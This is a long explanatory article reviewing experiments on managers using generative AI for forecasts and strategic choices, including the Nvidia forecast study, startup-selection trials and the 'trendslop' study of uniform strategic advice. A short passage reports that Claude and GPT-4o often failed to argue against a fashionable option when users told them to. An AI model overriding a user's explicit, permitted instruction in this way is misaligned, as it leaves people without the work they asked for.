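A laboratory experiment cannot show how often real bosses behave this way, but Elliott describes a similar pressure at the top of companies. In his example to Batchelder, a chief financial officer puts a marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and questions her about it, although she knows the context and has spent weeks on the work. Next time, she might reasonably run the campaign through ChatGPT first and remove whatever it flags. But experts who see AI as a threat to their authority have a reason to reject good advice.

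## Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price with ChatGPT

In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Researchers can check share price forecasts made with AI advice against the real outcome within weeks.

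Çelebi (2025) describes the experiment's design in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Participants saw a recent chart of AI chipmaker Nvidia's share price, which had risen steeply, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the question in small groups of peers and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

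| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | +$5.11 | −$2.20 |
| Accuracy after the revision | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts with decimals | More common | Less common |

Parra-Moyano and colleagues treat decimals as a sign of overconfidence, since nobody can predict a share price to the cent.

### One share price for 300 people

Random assignment makes it credible that ChatGPT and peers moved the forecasts in different directions. The accuracy results are much weaker evidence because everyone forecast the same stock over the same month. If the price happened to end low, lowered forecasts would look better regardless of the reasoning behind them.

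Call the average first forecast F, which was similar in both groups. The ChatGPT group's average rose to F + 5.11 and the peer group's fell to F − 2.20. A revision brings a forecast closer to the outcome only if the outcome lies beyond the halfway point between the old forecast and the new one. Those halfway points are

F + 5.11/2 ≈ F + 2.56 and F − 2.20/2 = F − 1.10

This leaves three possible results. To roughly estimate their chances, suppose F was $120 and the final price followed a bell curve around F with a standard deviation of $12, or 10%. These assumptions are invented, and the calculation treats everyone in each group as having made the group's average forecast.

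| Price after a month | ChatGPT group | Peer group | Chance in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1.10 below F | Less accurate | More accurate | 46% |
| Between the two halfway points | Less accurate | Less accurate | 12% |
| More than $2.56 above F | More accurate | Less accurate | 42% |

The published result matches the first row, but the opposite result was almost as likely and would have led to the headline that ChatGPT improves executives' forecasts. Recruiting 3,000 people instead of 300 would not have changed these odds. Using 30 stocks over several different months would have helped much more.

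Part of the peer group's improvement may be real, because talking lets people average their opinions. Suppose three managers forecast $100, $120 and $140, and the price turns out to be $130. Their errors are $30, $10 and $10, about $17 on average. If they all settle on $120, the average of their forecasts, each is wrong by only $10. Moving to the group's average never increases the average error, wherever the price ends up. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) also cites earlier research in which deliberation made teams of human experts more accurate. The managers who used ChatGPT could not benefit from such discussion, so the experiment compared AI with a rather good alternative.

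No reported group revised its forecasts without ChatGPT or peer discussion, so the effect of either can't be separated from the effect of thinking again. If people who thought again on their own would have raised their forecasts by $2 on average, then ChatGPT raised them by about $3 more and peer discussion lowered them by about $4. If they would have lowered their forecasts by $2, peer discussion had almost no effect on the average. Parra-Moyano and colleagues sensibly recommend combining AI with human discussion, but none of their participants used both.

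### Five explanations

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest five reasons for the difference between the groups. The experiment did not test any of them separately, because it varied only whether people consulted ChatGPT or each other.

Extrapolation, the assumption that a past trend will continue, has the best outside support. Nvidia had been rising, so ChatGPT may have predicted a further rise. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested models directly and found that they extended recent trends too far, although individual stocks tend to reverse in the short run. The models were also generally too optimistic. The paper's 2024 version found the same extrapolation when ChatGPT was given price charts instead of numbers, and a very similar pattern in Claude. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of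 a talk by Green, better prompts reduced extrapolation only modestly, even though the models demonstrably had knowledge of such biases.

A test with a falling stock would help show whether ChatGPT passed this bias on to the executives. If the ChatGPT group lowered its forecasts for such a stock, extrapolation would be the likely cause, but if it raised them, general optimism would be a better explanation.

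Another suggested explanation is that ChatGPT seemed authoritative. Its detailed, confident answers impressed many executives, who may have given them more weight than their own judgement. To test this, researchers would need to give people the same forecast under different labels, as Glickman and Sharot did with faces, or with and without the detail. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a pension experiment that varies the detail. Everyone chooses a portfolio, sees one recommended by an AI and can then revise their choice, but only some people also see a paragraph explaining the recommendation. The Nvidia participants could get numbers and reasons together, so their results don't show which persuaded them.

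Two other possible explanations are that ChatGPT has no "fear of heights" when a price has soared, and that people in a group hear other views and don't want to look naive. Averaging alone cannot explain the peer group's lower forecasts, since it would have left the group's mean unchanged. Someone must have argued for caution, or the highest forecasters must have moved furthest. A model told to argue for caution, or a list of the other managers' forecasts without any discussion, might have had the same effect.

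The last explanation is an illusion of knowledge, in which access to a sophisticated tool makes people feel that they know more than they do. The experiment's evidence for this is the increased use of decimals, but a manager who copies $142.37 from ChatGPT may be no surer of it than one who writes $142. Asking for a range that the price would probably stay within would have been a better measure, although it too would need many stocks. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, 2025), 200 people planned events and could ask an AI for help. Those who asked became more confident in the AI, while those who declined became more confident in themselves. This does not look much like AI users overestimating their own knowledge, though the task was very different.

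Managers are also overconfident without AI. For *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) collected sales forecasts from over 6,000 US firms and paid for accuracy. The forecasts were biased and too precise, especially at smaller firms. Chen and colleagues found that the models' confidence ranges were also too narrow, but in the 2024 version of their paper, this problem was much less severe for ChatGPT than for surveyed executives.

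### Experiments in which AI helped forecasters

A larger experiment had a much more favourable result. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people recruited online answered six questions in November 2023 about figures for the end of December, such as how many commercial flights would be operating worldwide. Some used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Others used the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. A control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

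Compared with the control group, errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the deliberately biased one. Oddly, the biased assistant helped just as much even though its own forecasts were worse on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean by 471%.

One of the six questions accounts for much of this result. It asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, but many people seem to have given Bitcoin's dollar price instead. The biased assistant produced far higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. If one question can change which assistant looks better, a single share price is very weak evidence for judging ChatGPT.

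Schoenegger and colleagues also had no group working without AI, so they acknowledge that their assistants could in principle have been worse than no assistant, though they consider this unlikely.

The different results are more likely due to how much people already knew than to the Nvidia model's lack of live market data. That lack is an important limit, since the executives had seen a more recent price chart, but GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access in the larger experiment and still helped. The current share price is a good starting point for forecasting next month's price, and advice can easily make a forecast based on it worse. Few people have any idea how many commercial flights there are, so even a rough figure from a model can save them from a huge error. The helmet manager may have a good starting point when she forecasts next month's sales in Denmark but lack one when she estimates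 the size of the Brazilian market.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study that compared teams with and without AI. Its main results cover 77 people in teams of three, who forecast events on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Some teams had access to one of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. Everyone entered their own probabilities, and Ming graded them with the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), here multiplied by 100. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 4, and always answering 50% scores 25.

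| Forecasters | People | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Teams without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI users who mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| AI users who checked an earlier guess with it | 9 | 31.7 |
| AI users who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone | – | 5.5 |

Overall, the AI users averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than the teams without AI and far worse than the models alone. Those who used AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to reinforce their view instead of challenging it.

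These differences between users are only suggestive. Ming sorted people into the three styles afterwards, two of the groups had nine members each, and those who reasoned with the AI also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. Even the weakest model scored 7.1 on its own, so the people who "adopted" AI answers cannot have simply copied them.

Field studies of retail forecasting are closer to everyday management, and their results are mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises two of them. In a bakery business, AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell, perhaps because shops ran out of bread sooner. In a large retail experiment, automated forecasts did best over short, highly uncertain periods, while human input improved them over longer, stable ones. Entering Brazil would be uncertain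 and take a long time, so neither result applies directly.

### How well AI forecasts in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on standard questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing forecasting test.

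Harford (2026) gives more recent scores in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Always answering 50% earns 50 points, and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters score 68.9 and the best specialised AI 68.8, both closer to 50 than to 100. Ordinary people score 62.8, and models without special tuning score just over 61.

The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty between those questions and the ones AI answers today. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human score. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute itself says the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

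Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and AI programs the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every program. In the spring round, Metaculus could not establish which side was better, even with 99 shared questions.

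These systems are much better equipped than the ChatGPT that the executives consulted. They usually search for news, break a question into parts and combine several forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus overview, cites a test in which removing one system's search tools multiplied its Brier score by 3.6. Search doesn't prevent every error, though. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a study for Spain's securities regulator, found outdated information and financial misconceptions in stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity.

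Ordinary chatbots are catching up with the specialised systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) estimated that they were only about six months behind. As chatbots improve, managers who forecast well-defined events may lose more by ignoring AI than by following it, because most of Ming's participants would have done better to submit the model's answer unchanged.

A share price is a harder test of forecasting because it already reflects the forecasts of many well-informed investors. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of an AI forecasting company says the company's portfolio was beating the stock market by 25%, though Alexander notes that this could be luck. Harford reports that AI predicts interest-rate decisions about as well as markets do.

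The helmet manager needs a conditional forecast, such as how many helmets the company will sell if it enters Brazil. Alexander lists such questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting.

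## Choosing between startups with AI help and little time

Managers often have to choose between two options and may have only minutes to decide. Kanis and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, tested whether an AI model helps with such a choice. Their analysis covers 348 people, recruited online, who had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. The participants judged which of two startups would be more successful.

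Both startups had sought money in 2023 on Kickstarter, a website where people help fund products before they reach the market. Vitaloop, which offered a portable water-filter bottle, raised its money, delivered on time and went on to sell through other shops. Tidee, which offered a charging and storage unit for power sockets, did none of these things. Participants watched each startup's pitch video, listed pros and cons as an investor might, then chose between the two.

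The researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without GPT-4o in a chat window, and with or without a time limit. The limit was three minutes per startup, including the video, and 20 seconds for the final choice.

| | No limit, no AI | No limit, AI | Limit, no AI | Limit, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87 | 85 | 105 | 71 |
| Chose the right startup | 62.07% | 65.88% | 54.29% | 64.79% |
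| Breadth | 4.10 | 9.42 | 3.23 | 4.15 |
| Depth | 2.39 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 1.48 |
| Consensus | −1.01 | −2.00 | −0.87 | −1.23 |

Kanis and colleagues call the ability to choose correctly "strategic foresight". By this they mean predicting strategic outcomes, rather than foresight teams' practice of exploring several possible futures.

### Mental representations

Breadth, depth and consensus describe a person's mental representation, the simplified picture of a problem that guides how she interprets it. *Thirty Years of Managerial Mental Representations* (Becker, Laureiro-Martinez and Zagorac-Uremović, 2026) lists other names for much the same idea, including mental model, schema and cognitive frame. According to *Mental Representation and the Discovery of New Strategies* (Csaszar and Levinthal, 2016), these pictures affect which alternatives managers consider and how much they expect to gain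 from each. If the helmet manager thinks of Brazil only as a place with many cyclists, she may never ask how quickly a local factory could copy her helmet.

Nobody can observe such a picture directly, so Kanis and colleagues worked from the lists of pros and cons. They used three language models to sort every point into one of ten categories, such as market size, costs and value to the customer, and then calculated three measures:

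- Breadth is the number of categories a person mentioned, added up over the two startups, so the maximum is 20.
- Depth is the average number of points per category.
- Consensus is the closeness of a person's mix of categories to the average mix of all participants. It is a distance with a minus sign, so −1 means closer agreement than −2.

Suppose someone writes three points about the bottle's value to customers, one about its cost, and two about the socket unit's value to customers. Her breadth is 2 + 1 = 3, and her depth is 6/3 = 2.

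Without a time limit, AI more than doubled average breadth, from 4.10 to 9.42, and cut average depth from 2.39 to 1.59. Under the three-minute limit, breadth rose only from 3.23 to 4.15. Multiplying average breadth by average depth gives a rough estimate of how many points each person wrote. With no limit, AI users wrote about 15 and the others about 10. Under the limit, AI users wrote about six and the others about eight, probably because typing questions and reading answers took up much of the AI users' time.

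The experiment's design produced part of the gain in breadth. The researchers gave GPT-4o hidden instructions to answer any request for pros and cons with ten of each, labelled with the same ten categories they used to score the lists. Anyone who pasted the full answer for both startups would have scored 20. A chatbot without these instructions might broaden people's lists much less.

Still, GPT-4o brought up matters that people tend to miss. The share of points about topics such as costs, operations and competitors rose from 17% to 42% without a time limit, and from 13% to 30% with one. Training in strategy has a similar effect. In *Learning Strategic Representations*, Heshmati and Csaszar (2023) found that 2,269 business students paid more attention to industry and competition after a strategy course than before it. But the students' representations also became deeper and their decisions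 improved. A model can add a point about competitors in seconds, but the person may not understand why it matters. Kanis and colleagues warn managers about such "copy-and-paste representations".

### Why none of the differences was significant

AI users chose the right startup more often, by 3.8 percentage points without a time limit and 10.5 points with one. Neither difference was statistically significant, mainly because the groups were small. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published figures, run from about 11 points worse with AI to 18 points better without a time limit, and from 4 points worse to 25 points better with one. To reliably detect a true gain of ten points, the researchers would have needed roughly 370 people in each group, but they analysed only 348 across all four.

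The result is therefore consistent with anything from no benefit to a large one. Kanis and colleagues say it should not count as a negative verdict on AI in strategic decisions.

The 10.5-point difference may also be too large. The researchers excluded 37% of the people who had both AI and a time limit, compared with less than 8% in each of the other groups. Most of the people excluded from the study had misunderstood the task or left out essential answers. If using AI under a time limit overwhelmed some participants, removing them would make AI look more helpful. With everyone included, 61% of AI users under the limit chose correctly, compared with 54% of those without AI.

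A finer measure gives even less sign of a benefit. Participants also rated each startup's likelihood of success from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated

(V − T) / (V + T)

where V is the rating for Vitaloop and T the rating for Tidee. Someone who gave them 70 and 50 would score 20/120, or about 0.17. Without a limit, AI users averaged 0.13 and the others 0.16, so AI users saw slightly less difference between the winner and the loser.

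These results all come from one pair of startups, so they have the same weakness as the Nvidia experiment, in which everyone forecast a single outcome. When Kanis and colleagues repeated the startup experiment with a milk frother that had succeeded and an electric wagon that had failed, AI significantly improved predictions under the time limit. The conclusion that AI does not help therefore did not hold for the second pair, but two pairs are too few to say how often it helps.

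### An assistant that only knew the pitch

The researchers checked that GPT-4o had no prior information about the startups, then gave it transcripts of the pitch videos and told it to use nothing else. This kept it from inventing facts or drawing on how the startups had turned out, but it also limited the model to little more than rearranging what participants had just heard. A manager's usual chatbot could search for competing products, customer complaints and the founders' earlier companies.

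The instruction to give ten pros and ten cons may have made the answers even less useful, because GPT-4o had to list equal numbers whether or not the evidence was balanced. It also gave each point a weight from 0 to 7, which could have favored one side. But in a sample answer about Tidee that Kanis and colleagues print, the weights add up to 57 for the startup and 56 against it. This answer may not be typical, but it would not have helped anyone see that Tidee was going to fail. A company that asks a model for equal numbers of strengths and weaknesses can expect the same problem.

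Models can do much better at this kind of task when researchers ask them for a prediction. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter in the autumn of 2025. Several models received anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted, for every pair of projects, which would raise more. The researchers registered the predictions before anyone knew the results.

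Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that is now old, put 79% of the pairs of projects in the right order. A ranking built from the judgements of 346 managers got 56% right, which was not significantly better than guessing. The best of three investors with business-school training got 67% right. With only 30 projects, Gemini's lead over that investor could be due to chance, but its lead over the managers was clear. Combining human and AI rankings did not beat the best model.

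GPT-4o was older than most of these models, and nobody tested it alone on the two startups, so the gap between the experiments has several possible causes. One possibility is that Csaszar and colleagues made each model compare two projects and choose one, whereas GPT-4o discussed one startup at a time and left the choice to the user. Their outcome, money raised, was also narrower, since a project can raise a lot and never deliver its product.

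### Whether AI made people's lists less alike

AI users' lists scored lower on consensus, both with and without a time limit. Consensus measures how close a list is to the average of all 348 people, more than half of whom had no AI. It does not measure how similar AI users' lists were to one another, so this result need not contradict the experiment at Boston Consulting Group, in which consultants with GPT-4 had less diverse ideas.

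An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose ten people judge one startup. Six work alone and mention only its value to customers. Four use AI and paste in the same answer, which covers all ten categories. Count each category as 1 if a person mentions it and 0 if not. Everyone mentions value to customers, so its average is 1. Four people in ten mention each of the other nine categories, so their average is 0.4. The distances from the average are

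- without AI: 9 × 0.4 = 3.6
- with AI: 9 × 0.6 = 5.4

The AI users are further from the average and so have lower consensus, although their four lists are identical.

Broad lists also tend to lie further from the average when most people write narrow ones. In the startup experiment, breadth and consensus had a correlation of −0.80, where −1 would mean that one always fell as the other rose. Much of the drop in consensus is therefore probably the gain in breadth measured a second time. AI users without a limit differed from one another in breadth more than three times as much as people without AI did, but that may only be because some pasted the whole answer and others a few lines. To find out whether their ideas converged, researchers would have to compare AI users' lists with each other, point by point. Convergence would matter because many competing firms may use the same model.

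Earlier research suggests one reason broader lists might not have improved predictions. In an exercise with 358 business students, *Individual and Organizational Antecedents of Strategic Foresight* (Csaszar and Laureiro-Martínez, 2018) found that breadth and agreement with the consensus were both associated with better foresight. AI raised breadth and lowered consensus, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The new data offer little support for this idea, because neither breadth nor consensus was significantly related to choosing the right startup. A likelier explanation is that people copied parts of their lists from a model, which made the lists a poor measure of what they thought.

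### Information overload and ownership

After the task, participants rated how they had experienced it.

| Average rating | No limit, no AI | No limit, AI | Limit, no AI | Limit, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 2.05 | 2.61 | 4.26 | 5.56 |
| Information overload | 1.59 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 3.46 |
| Psychological ownership | 5.59 | 4.96 | 5.16 | 4.45 |

Information overload is the feeling of having more information than one can process. AI users with no time limit felt as overloaded as people without AI who had three minutes. AI also made people feel more rushed, even without a time limit. A manager who turns to AI because she is short of time may therefore feel even more rushed.

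Psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, fell by about half a standard deviation with AI. People who had copied points from GPT-4o were right to feel less ownership of their lists. But this could still cause trouble in a company, where someone has to defend a plan in front of colleagues. If the helmet manager tells her board that Brazilian rivals could easily copy the product, and a director asks how she knows, "the model listed it" is a poor answer. A manager who feels less attached to an analysis may also find it easier to abandon when it turns out to be wrong. The experiment did not test either possibility.

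AI users also remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. Under the time limit, they recalled 1.44 on average, compared with 1.99 for people without AI. They remembered even fewer of the points that came from GPT-4o.

### Moderate and heavy use

If too much AI output overwhelms people, a moderate amount might work better than a lot or none. *Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight* (Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni, 2026) reports this pattern in an experiment with 252 professionals who assess new products. The experiment took place at an Italian university in September 2023 and used the ChatGPT of that time.

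Participants had 90 minutes to suggest ways to develop a new vacuum cleaner from Kickstarter. Three of the four groups first had to imagine the company's next ten years, including its resources and changes in technology, the economy and politics. This exercise resembles the work of foresight teams more than picking a winner does. Two of these groups used ChatGPT for the exercise, but not for the product ideas. Three experts scored the ideas from 3 to 9 for business potential, originality and feasibility.

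| Group (63 people each) | Exchanges with ChatGPT | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No foresight exercise | None | 5.10 |
| Foresight exercise | None | 6.25 |
| Foresight exercise | 5 to 15 | 7.20 |
| Foresight exercise | 16 or more | 5.35 |

Cristofaro and colleagues conclude that moderate AI use strengthens the link between foresight and innovative behaviour, while heavy use and no use both weaken it. The differences in scores are large for groups of this size, and random assignment makes a causal effect of the conditions credible. In interviews and written answers, heavy users often complained of too much information, while people without AI said they had stuck to their first ideas.

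The claim that AI strengthens the effect of a foresight exercise goes further than the study's design allows, because no group used AI without doing the exercise. Moderate AI use may simply help people come up with product ideas, whatever they have done beforehand. The exercise also helped without AI, since the group that did only the exercise scored 1.15 points higher than the group that did neither.

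The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Cristofaro and colleagues argue that moderate use kept people mentally engaged, and they measured engagement by time spent on the task. Moderate users took 61 minutes on average, heavy users 45 and people without AI 34. Heavy users spent longer than people without AI but had worse ideas. Time spent is also a weak measure of thought, because chatting with a model takes time whether or not the user is thinking hard.

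A company should not adopt 15 exchanges as a limit. The researchers chose that number by looking at graphs from a pilot with 18 people, most of them doctoral students. They also required heavy users to reach at least 16 exchanges, so some may have kept asking questions after they stopped finding the answers useful, unlike a manager who asks 20 questions because each answer raises another. The number of exchanges is also a crude measure of how much a person has to read. Participants who used AI in the startup experiment sent fewer than four prompts on average, below the range for moderate use, and still felt more overloaded than those without it.

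### A trial with a real acquisition

Researchers at Bocconi University have built a system called Aristotle that is meant to make managers reason about causes instead of giving them a list. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo et al., 2026) describes a test of a simplified version with 976 managers. Each wrote a plan for a startup that would halve restaurants' food waste, then revised it either alone, with GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, which also ran on GPT-4o.

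Compared with revising alone, both kinds of AI made managers more confident in their plans. GPT-4o also improved the plans slightly, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in experts' ratings. Aristotle raised managers' estimates of their own chances the most but did not improve the experts' ratings on average. It did improve the plans of the 184 people with at least ten years of management experience. The paper says Aristotle did this without inflating their confidence, but the paper's own estimates show that their confidence rose significantly. The rise may have been justified, since their plans were better. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the only evidence of their quality is the experts' opinions.

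The same team is now testing AI help with a real acquisition. According to AEA RCT Registry's *Theory-Based Acquisition Strategies* (2025), at least 400 experienced managers from medical technology and biotechnology will assess a September 2025 deal by the biotechnology company Biogen. Some will have only web search, some will also have ChatGPT running GPT-5.4, and others will have web search and Aristotle. They will decide whether to go ahead, name the highest price they would pay, and estimate the chances that the seller accepts and that the deal makes money.

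The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, last updated on 6 May 2026, contains no results and gives 31 December 2026 as the end date. In the original plan, one main outcome was experts' ratings of the written strategies. The registry's record of changes shows that in April 2026, before the trial began, the team replaced these ratings with measures that include the accuracy of managers' forecasts. The change makes the trial a better test of foresight but a much slower one, because the researchers will judge the deal against seven goals set by the board, over the three years after the deal closed.

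Like the Nvidia experiment, the trial depends on a single outcome, because all the managers assess the same deal. The deal closed in November 2025 and the managers can search the web, so some may find out what happened unless the researchers disguise it well. The first publication will compare the forecasts with how Biogen's share price moved around the announcement. The main comparison, with how the acquired business performs, will not be possible before the last quarter of 2028.

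## Strategic advice that barely changes with the company

The Biogen trial will take years to show how well managers judged a single deal with AI help. A quicker test of AI advice is to describe many different companies to a model and see whether its recommendations change. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, found that the recommendations mostly stayed the same, favoring strategies popular in current management writing. The researchers call this "trendslop", which Levina defines as "the propensity for AI to opt for buzzy ideas over reasoned solutions".

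### Seven models and seven choices

The researchers asked seven leading models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to make seven choices between opposite strategies, and ran each choice 50 times. Most models preferred differentiation (offering something distinctive) to commoditisation (selling a standard product at a low price). They also preferred augmentation (using technology to help workers) to automation (using it to replace them), and long-term to short-term goals.

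The other four choices were whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths, centralise or decentralise, compete or collaborate, and change radically or incrementally. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, reports that the models differed noticeably only on the first. ChatGPT tended to favour exploration, while other models leaned towards existing strengths.

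The researchers tried to shift GPT-5's answers in follow-ups with more than 15,000 trials each. Changing the prompt moved its answers on differentiation and augmentation by less than 2%. This supports the marketing blog Winsome Marketing's conclusion that better prompts don't fix the problem, at least for these two choices. In the other choices, reversing the order of the two options cut biased answers by 19%.

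Adding details about the company shifted answers by 11% on average, which The Weekly AI Marketing Brief, a newsletter, treats as a small effect. The average doesn't show how the change was spread across companies. GPT-5's advice may have become slightly less firm for every company, or it may have reversed for one company in nine and stayed the same for the rest. The second pattern would be useful if the reversals were for companies that needed different advice.

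A small replication, *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, suggests that context can matter much more. It reports 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now old, on four strategic choices. When the prompt described a specific organisation, GPT-4o reversed its recommendation and gave a direct answer 98% of the time, up from 72%. This result is tentative because there were only about ten runs for each combination of model, choice and prompt. "Context" can also mean anything from the word "startup" to three years of accounts, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect.

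### The order of the options

The 19% drop suggests that part of the apparent strategic preference came from the order of the options. Suppose a model recommends the long term in 90 of 100 runs when it is listed first, and in 70 of 100 when it is listed second. The average over both orders is 80%, so researchers who always listed the long term first would overstate the model's preference by ten points.

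Newer models have largely lost this weakness, at least when they judge the quality of other answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five language models from 2026 as judges and found position bias in none of them. An answer's emotional tone, appeals to authority and length still influenced their verdicts. If the same is true of strategic advice, the order in which the helmet manager mentions the Brazilian distributors should matter little, but describing one more warmly could affect the recommendation.

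### Whether a fixed preference is a mistake

According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, the researchers expected varied answers from models that were using the details of each situation. But varied advice can be worse than uniform advice. Suppose differentiation is right for 80 of 100 companies and low cost is right for the other 20. A model that always recommends differentiation is right 80 times. A model that recommends it to 80 companies picked at random, and low cost to the rest, is right on average

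0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 times.

To do better than the fixed answer, a model has to recognise the exceptions. If it recommends low cost to x of the 20 companies that need it, and mistakenly to y of the 80 that don't, it is right

80 + x − y

times, so it beats the fixed answer only if x is larger than y. The trendslop study had no measured outcomes, so it cannot say which of its answers were wrong. A steady preference is an error only where the other option would have been better.

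Some choices have no single right answer. *EconEvals* (2025) gives the example of a manager who assigns tasks to workers and has to trade efficiency against equality. A model that always favours equality has a consistent priority, which a company may not share.

The preference for the long term is the easiest to fault. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary, models favoured it even where short-term measures might be critical for survival, and a ten-year plan does little to help a company that will run out of cash in three months. The preference for differentiation is harder to fault. The helmet company might do well with a distinctive helmet for young professionals in São Paulo, but the delivery riders who would buy most of the helmets probably want a cheap one.

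The labels may also have influenced the result. Few executives would say that they want to commoditise their product, though many companies profit from having the lowest costs. A model that rejects "commoditisation" might still recommend "lower costs than any competitor". Romasanta and colleagues themselves blame such associations. In the text that models learn from, words such as "differentiation" and "collaboration" have positive associations, while "commodification" and "hierarchy" have negative ones. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a mainly conceptual paper, similarly traces models' strengths and failures to their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training data.

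Later training probably matters too. When researchers in the replication directly told the models to argue against the fashionable option, Claude failed to comply 75% of the time and GPT-4o 27.5%. Claude kept its advice collaborative even when told to argue for aggressive competition. The paper attributes this to values Claude acquired in reinforcement learning. The two models presumably learned from much the same internet text, so word associations alone would not easily explain the large difference.

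### The advice to do both

Outside an experiment, a model doesn't have to pick one option. The University of Duisburg-Essen's summary reports that models often recommended both options when they were free to, such as differentiation together with the lowest costs. Rogelberg adds that ChatGPT sometimes did this even when the researchers asked it to choose one.

Suppose the helmet company has 10 million kroner to spend on Brazil. A local factory that makes helmets cheap enough for delivery riders would cost 8 million, and a new design and an advertising campaign aimed at professionals would cost 7 million. If the model recommends both plans, the manager still has to choose between them, which is what she asked for help with. If she splits the money equally, she can afford neither. The advice is also hard to prove wrong, because it includes whichever plan would have succeeded.

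Pursuing two goals makes sense when one pays for the other. Allen and McDonald (2026) tested models on this kind of problem in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, using a simulation from business-school courses. A player runs a fictional battery company for up to eight years. An established battery brings in about 80% of the company's revenue at the start but will eventually become obsolete. A newer technology could grow very quickly, but only after years of investment. Players usually do best by protecting the old business while making modest, early investments in the new one. Spreading the research budget over too many projects is a common way to fail.

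### Models that neglected the long term

Allen and McDonald ran 34 models through the simulation. They disguised the names of the company and its products so that the models could not recall published solutions. Several models from around early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, scored higher than the average of 249 business students. Newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored lower than the students, partly because they spent too much on the established business. In one typical answer, GPT-5 stopped all research on the new technology because it would take too long to pay off.

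This is nearly the opposite of the trendslop result, in which models answering multiple-choice questions favoured the long term and ChatGPT favoured exploration. When given a budget to allocate, GPT-5 cut the long-term project. A model's answer to a general strategy question may therefore be a poor guide to what it will recommend when money is limited.

Some owners would rate the newer models higher than the scoring does. It gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year. GPT-5 did well on profit, so an owner who planned to sell the company's assets after eight years might have preferred it. The students also had an advantage, because their course covered this dilemma.

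Prompts had a large effect in this test. When Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 improved slightly. But o3-mini, the best performer under the original instructions, invested so heavily in the new technology that it lost money and was fired before the simulation ended. A manager who tries to correct a model's preference with a firm instruction could likewise push it too far the other way.

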